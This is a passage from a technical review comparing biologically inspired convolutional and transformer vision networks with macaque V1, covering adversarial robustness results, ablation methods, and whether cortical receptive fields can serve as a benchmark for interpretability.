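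The uniform version differs from the macaque version in its combinations of parameters as well as their proportions. In macaques, cells that prefer high spatial frequencies rarely have a small n_x, and cells that prefer low ones rarely have a large n_x. Both combinations are more common in the uniform version because each parameter is drawn independently. Barbulescu and colleagues estimated each filter group's influence on the rest of the network by multiplying the number of filters, their average response and the average size of their outgoing weights. For groups that occur in both versions, the later layers learned similar weights (r = 0.75). But the most influential groups were very small filters tuned to fine detail in the uniform version, and larger filters tuned to somewhat coarser detail in the macaque version.

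A rough calculation shows why tiny filters might do harm. In the original VOneNet, 224 pixels cover 8°, so the highest frequency allowed, 5.6 cycles per degree, has a period of 5 pixels. With n_x = n_y = 0.1, the smallest value allowed, the envelope has a standard deviation of half a pixel. Most of the filter's weight then falls on a single pixel, and any noise in that pixel passes directly into the response. With n_x = n_y = 0.5, the filter averages over several dozen pixels. Noise can't be the full explanation, since the uniform version also did worse on corruptions that add no noise.

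This is decent evidence that the make-up of the population affects performance, even when the range of each property stays the same. It doesn't show that the macaque proportions are the best. Any other distribution that avoided tiny high-frequency filters might do as well, but the experiment didn't test one.

### Stronger attacks and a substitute without biology

The attacks on VOneNet were weak. In one version, they could change each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255, or a quarter of a level in the milder setting. Su and Kempe (2022) allowed eight levels, a common standard, in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*. They put each fixed stage in front of a simple convolutional network and used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

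| Network | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock with its usual noise | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| VOneBlock without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% |
| Wavelet stage with constant noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Wavelet stage with constant noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% |
| Ordinary network trained on attacked images | 58.1% | 31.5% |

The wavelet stage is a scattering transform, a standard mathematical cascade of filters at several scales, with no parameters taken from recordings. It was twice as accurate under attack as the VOneBlock, with about the same accuracy on clean images. Under a second set of attacks, the wavelet stage with the smaller noise was again more accurate, scoring 39.8% to the VOneBlock's 27.6%, where guessing would score 10%.

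CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so they may be a poor fit for filters designed for 224-pixel images. Still, Su and Kempe make a good case that resistance to attacks doesn't depend on copying the macaque distributions. The evidence for those distributions comes from tests on corrupted images, which Su and Kempe did not run.

### Adding one mechanism at a time

Pogoncheff and colleagues, whose modified ResNet-50 came close to V1 on the 22 grating and texture properties, also tested each of their changes alone. They scored each network on those properties and on how well it predicted V1 neurons' responses by regression, and averaged the scores over three training runs.

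| Change to ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Prediction of V1 neurons | V1 properties | Surround modulation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 0.295 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Centre-surround filters | 61.0% | 0.304 | 0.786 | 0.773 |
| Local receptive fields | 60.9% | 0.300 | 0.799 | 0.847 |
| Divisive normalisation | 60.6% | 0.271 | 0.815 | 0.860 |
| Tuned normalisation | 60.8% | 0.274 | 0.820 | 0.852 |
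| Cortical magnification | 54.8% | 0.370 | 0.805 | 0.664 |

Most differences in the property score are about as large as the variation between runs. Surprisingly, adding centre-surround filters to imitate surround effects slightly lowered the surround score. A network with enough layers can produce these effects without the added filters, which may have interfered with them.

Whether a change made a network more V1-like also depended on which of the two kinds of V1 score was used. Cortical magnification improved the prediction of neurons by a quarter without changing the property score, while both kinds of normalisation raised the property score slightly and lowered prediction. Adversarial training of the network with all four changes, which include tuned but not divisive normalisation, raised prediction from 0.357 to 0.430 but lowered the property score from 0.852 to 0.829 and ImageNet accuracy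 from 55% to 45%.

Pogoncheff and colleagues also tested the networks on corrupted images, after retraining only the final classification layer on Tiny ImageNet. Of the changes in the table, only tuned normalisation raised accuracy, from 27.8% to 28.3%. Cortical magnification did not raise it, although it improved predictions of V1 neurons the most.

Centre-surround filters did much more in another design. Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, split some early layers of a network into two parallel pathways and added a fixed filter's output to each. (Babaiee's group later sorted the depthwise filters described earlier.) The "on" filter is a difference of Gaussians:

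on(x, y) = (A_c/γ²) · exp(−(x² + y²)/2γ²σ²) − A_s · exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²)

Here γ, which is below 1, is the ratio of the centre's radius to the surround's. The constants A_c and A_s make the positive weights add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1. The "off" filter is the same with all signs reversed. Setting the formula to zero at the centre's radius r gives the width without trial and error, as σ = (r/2γ) · √((1 − γ²)/(−ln γ)).

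The filters' weights add up to zero, so a uniform change in brightness doesn't affect their output. Inverting a picture, so that black becomes white, turns the "on" response into exactly the "off" response. The tests fit these properties.

| Test | Ordinary network | With on and off filters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet categories | 40.8% | 44.4% |
| Photographs of toys, same lighting as in training | 88.4% | 93.3% |
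| The same toys under five other lightings | 46.4% to 86.2% | 56.7% to 91.2% |
| The same toys with strong Gaussian noise | 26.5% | 70.4% |
| Handwritten digits with brightness inverted | 29.0% | 93.9% |

Babaiee and colleagues ran good controls. A network with the same two pathways but ordinary learned filters in place of the fixed ones reached 41.3% on ImageNet. When they let the on and off filters change during training, all 64 kept their centre-surround structure, and accuracy was 44.5%. Networks of this size apparently benefit from the pattern but don't learn it unaided, even though centre-surround kernels are the most common pattern in large depthwise networks. The effect was smaller in a ResNet-34, where accuracy rose from 61.7% to 63.4%.

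Gains of this sort evidently do not require orientation selectivity. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) reports that a stage modelled on processing before the cortex also made a standard network more robust to corruption. The on and off filters add little variety, since they share one shape and differ only in sign. The benefit comes from a specific useful computation, not from matching the spread of selectivity in V1.

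### Training networks to be less class-selective

Interpretability researchers often treat a unit that responds mainly to one category, such as dogs, as important to the network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by training networks to have more or less of such selectivity. For each unit they computed

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that drives it most and μ_rest its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has an SI of 0.5. They then added SI to the training objective:

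loss = −Σ_c y_c log ŷ_c − α μ_SI

The first term is the usual classification error, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the network's predicted probability for class c. In the second term, μ_SI is SI averaged over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer. A negative α penalises class selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

| Network and data | Average class selectivity | Test accuracy |
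|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 20 times lower | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1 point lower |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | raised, with α = 5 | falls to about 25% |

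Even the smallest reward for class selectivity lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy, so the networks learn about as much of it as they can tolerate.

A network trained with the penalty could remain class-selective by spreading each class over several units, much as InceptionV1 spreads its curve features. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest class selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, although it stayed above the selectivity of single units and hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. The penalty therefore reduced class selectivity in most of the network, rather than just spreading it across units.

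These results are very weak evidence about orientation selectivity. A unit that responds only to vertical edges has a circular variance close to 0, but vertical edges occur in pictures of nearly everything. If its mean response is 2.2 for buildings and 1.8 for all other classes, its SI is 0.1. A unit deep in the network might respond to dogs at any angle and have an SI close to 1 with no orientation tuning. A penalty on SI could therefore leave every edge detector intact.

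### Removing orientation-selective units

According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita (2018) found that networks with more orientation-selective units generalised better to new images, and that silencing the highly selective units in a trained network lowered classification accuracy more than silencing weakly selective ones. This is the most direct evidence here that orientation selectivity, a property physiologists measure, contributes to what a network does.

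Leavitt and Morcos emphasise two weaknesses of ablation, the silencing of units. If several units do the same job, removing one has little effect, which makes an important property look unimportant. The rest of a trained network has also adapted to the unit's presence, so damage from removing it doesn't show that the network needed to learn such units. For these reasons, ablation studies of class selectivity have produced conflicting results. Removing single class-selective units often left overall accuracy unchanged, because gains on some classes offset losses on others, but removing many units in succession suggested that class selectivity helps.

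Choosing which units to remove is also a problem. A common method is to train a linear classifier on a layer's activity and treat the units with the most useful information as the important ones. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) checked such choices by ablation and argue that the method does not identify what the network relies on.

A cleaner test would copy Leavitt and Morcos's design but penalize orientation selectivity. The trainer could measure each unit's orientation selectivity (1 minus its circular variance) with gratings during training and add it to the loss, which would push networks towards little or no orientation tuning. If these networks classified photographs as well as ordinary networks do, orientation tuning would be convenient but unnecessary for this task. That outcome is conceivable. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (2008) concludes that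 orientation selectivity is unlikely to be critical for reducing redundancy in images, the purpose many theories of V1 assign to it, but leaves open its use for other tasks, such as inferring three-dimensional shape.

### Networks guided by brain recordings

Some researchers train a network to imitate recorded brain activity instead of choosing a property to build in. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to classify photographs while their second-to-last layer was also trained to imitate human brain scans from one of seven visual regions. Networks guided by later regions were more resistant to adversarial attacks than those guided by V1. Random targets, or brain responses paired with the wrong images, did not produce the same gains.

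Shao and colleagues asked whether the guided networks resist attacks because they rely on different spatial frequencies. An attack can change an image only by a limited amount, so it concentrates its changes where the network is most sensitive. The frequencies in the attack pattern therefore show which frequencies the network uses. Robustness was almost perfectly correlated with reliance on frequencies of 28 to 56 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.98), a middle band that earlier work had found people depend on to recognise objects. It also rose with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87).

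They then changed the networks' reliance on particular frequency bands directly, by scrambling the phases of all frequencies outside a chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training images. This destroys edges and shapes at the scrambled frequencies. The networks shifted towards the preserved band, but the effect on robustness differed from what the correlations suggested.

| Frequencies left intact | Effect on resistance to attack |
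|---|---|
| Middle band | lower, and lower still with more scrambled images |
| Low frequencies | unchanged or slightly higher |
| Middle band in some images, low frequencies in others | lower |

The shifts towards low frequencies were much larger than those in the brain-guided networks but improved robustness less. Scrambling the middle band alone also did less damage than scrambling the low band. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency reliance is mostly a by-product of learning a more brain-like representation.

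A near-perfect correlation across networks therefore did not identify a cause, so the correlation of 0.85 that motivated VOneNet and the 0.79 between V1 scores and human-like errors may not reflect causes either. The VOneNet ablations are consistent with the specific result, since removing the filters above 2 cycles per degree lowered accuracy under attack. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization* (Gavrikov, 2024) compared 48 networks without intervening on them and similarly found that no single bias, whether towards shape over texture, a critical frequency band, or low over high frequencies, tracked performance on all kinds of difficult images.

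Shao and colleagues shifted whole networks towards one frequency band, whereas cells in a small patch of cortex have many different preferred frequencies. Shao and colleagues suggest constraining the tuning of individual units instead. Barbulescu and colleagues did this for the first stage of a network and found that the distribution of tuning there did affect performance.

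## Should biological receptive fields be a benchmark for interpretation?

Interpretability researchers have a reason besides better performance to compare a network's units with cortical cells. Physiologists have spent decades describing what V1 cells respond to, and researchers might be able to check their explanations of what a network's units do against those descriptions.

Biological receptive fields could serve as a benchmark in three ways, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another. In method testing, researchers apply an interpretation technique, such as a sparse autoencoder, to a system they already understand and check whether it finds what is there. In feature confirmation, they treat a matching cell in the brain as evidence that a feature found in a network is real and not a by-product of the technique. In network grading, they use a whole network's similarity to cortex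 to judge how well built it is, or how well people understand it.

Part of the case for cortex applies to all three. Physiologists have published whole distributions of tuning properties as well as examples. The two fields also share measures, and Barrett and colleagues point out that receptive-field analysis, the standard way to study single neurons, has become standard for artificial units too. Biological vision evolved independently of any network's training code, so a trait that cortex and networks share is less likely to be an accident of either. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, add that the brain is "the only universally agreed-upon example" of intelligence, although they expect that artificial systems may surpass it.

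### Testing a method where the answer is known

In a well-known test of this kind, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and early Atari consoles, while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then applied neuroscientists' standard techniques to the simulated activity. Engineers know what every part of the chip does, so Jonas and Kording could check whether each conclusion was right.

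They counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single peak much like an orientation tuning curve. But none of the five they present is directly related to the pixel's brightness, and the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

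They also disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding, that a particular game may or may not need, so a neuroscientist who reported a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong about its function.

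The result matters for receptive fields because the tuning curves in this study were accurate. An interpretation method could recover the tuning of every cell in V1 and still give the wrong idea of what the cells do, so recovering known tuning is a weak test of a method.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip differs from a brain in that it has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time, and has elements with far fewer inputs than neurons. They also accept that tuning curves may be more justified in the brain because brain areas are more modular, though they warn that this "may well be an illusion".

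In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes testing neuroscience techniques on artificial networks instead. The networks' units share the basic design of neurons, but a researcher can observe and change every one of them. A technique passes if it leads to a hypothesis about how the network works and an experiment on the network then supports that hypothesis. Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* quotes a later paper in which Lindsay and David Bau call this "a much-needed test" of neuroscientists' tools.

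Lindsay counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. A researcher who already knows the answer may drift towards it and credit the technique with finding it. Test data that people design by hand also contain only the kinds of mechanism they already expect. Both worries apply to cortex as a benchmark. For example, someone who has read about Gabor functions will probably stop adjusting a sparse autoencoder's settings once striped features appear.

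A bigger problem is that cortex is not fully understood, as the chip is. If a technique had found corner detectors in V1 recordings in 2002, the result would have looked like a mistake then and like a success after Tang and colleagues' 2018 recordings. The known receptive fields reflect only the stimuli experimenters thought to show, and nobody knows how much is missing. Barrett and colleagues cite a chapter by Olshausen and Field titled "What is the other 85% of V1 doing?"

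A researcher could get around this by using a model whose filters are already known, such as the fixed V1 stage of a VOneNet, where the builders know the parameters of every Gabor filter. The researcher could mix the stage's outputs at random, give a sparse autoencoder only the mixture, count how many filters it recovered, and check whether it recovered the blobs as readily as the sharply tuned filters. This test would use what physiologists know about the variety in V1 without requiring that knowledge to be complete. However, it would cover only the first stage of vision, and Lindsay's worry about expected answers would still apply.

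*System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023) ran a check of this kind on the techniques that compare networks with brains. It replaced the brain recordings with activity from known models and tested whether regression and centred kernel alignment, another measure of similarity between two sets of responses, identified the right model. Their success varied considerably. A high score against real cortex deserves even more caution, because the right model may not be among the candidates.

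### Confirming that a feature is real

Olah and colleagues hoped that features first found in a network would later be found in animals. Feather and colleagues extend the idea to AI safety and want researchers to check that a mechanism found inside a model recurs across individuals, since otherwise it may be "a spurious, idiosyncratic observation".

A feature's match to a biological receptive field is stronger evidence that the network uses the feature when a false feature would be less likely to match. A hypothetical researcher starts out 50% sure that the network uses a feature.

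| | Edge detector | Unusual feature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a known match in cortex if the feature is real | 95% | 20% |
| Chance of a known match if it is not | 70% | 2% |
| Confidence after finding a match | 58% | 91% |
| Confidence after finding none | 14% | 45% |

A matching receptive field in visual cortex is only weak evidence that a network unit is an edge detector, because many processes produce edge-like filters. A match is strong evidence for a more unusual feature, but failing to find one is little evidence against it, because physiologists have looked for few such features.

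Critics object that a biological standard penalises features that are useful but not biological. This objection is serious only if people count a missing match against a feature, and there are good reasons to expect missing matches. Barrett and colleagues note that brains have to be extremely power-efficient, whereas networks have to fit into computer memory. The two systems may therefore use different features for the same job. The "unique" units that IT neurons predict poorly may be examples.

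Matches between artificial and biological receptive fields are also less independent than they look. Lindsay recounts that convolution and pooling layers are based on the simple and complex cells of the cat. If a convolutional network has units that resemble complex cells, the resemblance is partly due to its design. Vision transformers are based less on cortex, so a match with one of them would be more informative.

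Feature confirmation also assumes that the tuning of a single cell is the right thing to match. Barrett and colleagues cite studies in which clearly tuned neurons, such as simple cells, are relatively uncommon and neurons with ambiguous tuning carry a lot of information about the animal's task, especially as a population. Similarly, when researchers silenced units in artificial networks one at a time, a unit's selectivity for an object class had a correlation of only about −0.22 with the largest drop in accuracy for any class, accounting for about 5% of the variation. The summed size of a channel's weights was one of the best predictors of its importance.

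Lindsay concludes that single-cell tuning matters far less than its prominence in neuroscience suggests. But much of the evidence concerns selectivity for object classes, which is a poor guide to orientation tuning. Choosing the unit of comparison is a harder problem, because a learned feature may be spread over many units and not naturally correspond to any single cell.

Intervening on the network is a more direct way to confirm a feature, but it can mislead too. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, describes "localization illusions", in which an intervention links a group of units to a function they don't perform. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully also grows exponentially with the number of units. Silencing every subset of a layer with 64 channels would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ experiments. Evidence from cortex is therefore useful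 even though we can run any experiment on a network.

### Grading a whole network

Feather and colleagues argue for grading networks by how closely they match brains. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from a person's. Their NeuroAI Turing test also compares internal activity. A researcher picks a measure of distance between two sets of responses and computes it for every pair of animals, then for the model and each animal. The model has to resemble an animal only as closely as another animal does, so it passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

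Some familiar benchmarks leave little room for improvement. On a common set of macaque IT recordings, networks' agreement with the data is about 90% of the agreement between animals, so Feather and colleagues recommend seeking new data rather than further small gains. But in dorsomedial frontal cortex, an area outside the visual pathway, the best models fall far short.

A weak point of the test is that a model can pass because the data are poor. Many macaque studies use two animals, which gives at most two distances between animals and two between the model and the animals. A rank test on these four numbers cannot give a P-value below 1/3, so even a very bad model would pass that part of the test. The result would then depend on comparing averages. Feather and colleagues accept that limited or noisy data make the test lenient, and they propose collecting more.

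For tuning distributions, the shortage of cells per animal is severe. Ringach and colleagues recorded their 308 V1 cells from 26 macaques, about 12 per animal. Two samples of 12 cells from the same population typically differ by a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of about 0.3. A network could therefore miss much of the spread in V1 and still match one monkey's sample as closely as another monkey's would.

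The test works with any distance measure, which its developers count as a strength. They recommend the strictest mapping that suits the scientific question. For functional diversity, the choice of mapping decides the outcome, because a layer that passes under regression may contain no unit that resembles a recorded cell.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, object to grading networks by prediction at all. They borrow the example of a digital clock, which predicts a mechanical clock's time perfectly although the two work differently. Their evidence comes from networks that classify images using shortcuts. Members of the group trained a network on pictures of objects, adding small patches of pixels that revealed the category, so the network could classify the pictures without using the objects.

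They compared this network with macaque IT using representational similarity analysis, which measures whether two systems treat the same pairs of images as alike. For some placements of the patches, the network that relied on them matched IT as closely as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered images. Regression scores also rose sharply when the images contained the patches.

Different V1 benchmarks can also rank the same model very differently. Bowers and colleagues found that scores on the two V1 benchmarks then on the Brain-Score platform correlated at only 0.42 across models. One version of the MobileNet network scored 0.783 on the first, which put it in the top ten, and 0.245 on the second, which put it outside the top 110, so averaging its two scores would hide the difference.

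Bowers and colleagues want researchers to judge models by controlled experiments that vary one property of the stimulus at a time to test a hypothesis. Comparisons of tuning partly meet this demand, because gratings that differ only in orientation rule out most of the shortcuts that photographs allow. The critique therefore applies more to regression on photographs than to the 22 V1 properties. But two systems with the same distribution of tuning may produce it by different mechanisms.

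The journal published the critique with commentaries. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), a group that includes creators of Brain-Score, reply in *Let's move forward* that the critics dispute the leading models "without producing alternatives" and favour a fragmented approach, with separate models for separate phenomena. They plan to add more comparisons to the platform. This is a fair defence of a common benchmark, but it doesn't deal with the cheating networks, because even the best available model can predict neurons for the wrong reasons.

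Other commentators blame how people train and test networks. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report that the strategies of networks and people are diverging further as networks become larger and more accurate. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, would keep deep learning but choose stimuli and tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled action. If they are right, a network trained only to name objects may get a low cortical score because of its task rather than its design.

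Some experiments go beyond prediction by using one system to intervene on the other. Grujičić and Illari examine two of these in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*. In one, researchers used a network to design images that drove sites in V4 beyond their usual maximum. In the other, researchers replaced the activity of a network layer with recorded brain responses. Grujičić and Illari conclude that this work has improved the prediction and control of neurons but has not yet explained object recognition, because the evidence supports contradictory ways of assigning operations to parts of the system.

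People also tend to optimize for any benchmark, and then it stops measuring what it was meant to (Goodhart's law). Feather and colleagues reply that their test isn't tied to one measure, and that scores on existing benchmarks have levelled off or fallen. The V1 properties are a counterexample, since the Gabor model with the monkeys' receptive-field variety built in got the best score in the 2021 comparison. People understand that model because they wrote it, and a trained network would not become easier to understand by matching its score.

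### Are human-like networks easier to understand?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested whether people find the features of more human-like networks easier to understand. They first checked an older test, in which people see images that strongly activate a unit and then pick which of two new images also does. They replaced the informative images with ones from the middle of the unit's activation range, so people should have scored at chance, 50%.

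People still scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, apparently by ruling out what the unit did not respond to. In the older study, the ResNet-50 had scored higher for interpretability, at 83% to the transformer's 80%. Subtracting these baselines reverses the order, leaving about 23 points for the ResNet-50 and 27 for the transformer.

For the new test, Colin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer of six vision transformers. For each of 559 ImageNet pictures, they took the three features that mattered most to each model's classification. For every feature, people saw a synthetic preferred image, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture, and others described the feature in a few words. The analysis includes about 13,400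 responses from 377 people.

The click score depends on how strongly the feature is active at the clicked point. If p is the share of the picture with lower activity than that point, and p_μ is the share below the picture's average activity, then

s = 0.5 · p/p_μ  if p is below p_μ, and otherwise  s = 1 − 0.5 · (1 − p)/(1 − p_μ)

Colin and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 as chance, which is the score for a click at a place with average activity. But random clicks would average 0.75 − p_μ/2, where p_μ is the fraction of the picture with below-average activity. That is 0.5 if half the picture is above average, but only 0.35 if a fifth of it is. The scale therefore puts features that are active in small areas at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why they did well.

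Each description got one score for its similarity to the feature's top images, measured with an image–text model (chance is 0.19), and another for its similarity to other people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Model | Training | Click score (× 100) | Description fits the images | People agree | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
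| ViT-S (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The label-trained ViT-B beat all four newer models of the same size on every score except confidence. How the features were selected may have helped it, because they came from classifying ImageNet pictures, which is probably close to what the label-trained models learned to do. DINOv2 got the lowest click and agreement scores but the highest confidence, which fits the philosopher Carl Craver's remark, quoted by Lindsay, that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding."

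Colin and colleagues then correlated the scores with other properties of the six models.

| Property of the model | Click score | Description fits | People agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active in small areas | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Agrees with people on broad similarity (THINGS data) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Agrees with people on broad similarity (Levels data) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agrees with people on fine similarity (Levels data) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
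| Agrees with people on fine similarity (NIGHTS data) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Uses the same parts of the image as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at outlining objects | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |

Broad similarity compares things across categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, and fine similarity compares things within a category, such as two species of butterfly. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only the first two rows meet that threshold, but this is weak evidence that the other correlations are zero. Colin and colleagues call capability and interpretability largely unrelated, yet correlations of −0.5 to −0.8 are also compatible with a substantial trade-off. The models' judgments of fine similarity also tend to match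 people's about equally well, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything.

The study gives some support to grading networks by how they organise broad categories, but none to grading them by low-level resemblance to visual cortex. Its evidence about receptive fields is only indirect, because Colin and colleagues did not compare the models with neurons and studied only the last layer, far from the stages that resemble V1. Small active areas are the property closest to a cortical one, since V1 cells respond to small parts of the image, but a feature can be active in only a small area without resembling any cell. A more direct test would run the click task on the early layers of networks with and without a fixed V1 stage.

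Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start, and counted a feature as stable if the second autoencoder contained a similar one. The share of stable features ranged from 50% in CLIP to 84% in DINOv2. Excluding the unstable features changed each model's median click score by at most 3.3 points out of 100, so they were about as easy to locate as the stable ones. People's ability to make sense of a feature is therefore little evidence that a second autoencoder would find it.
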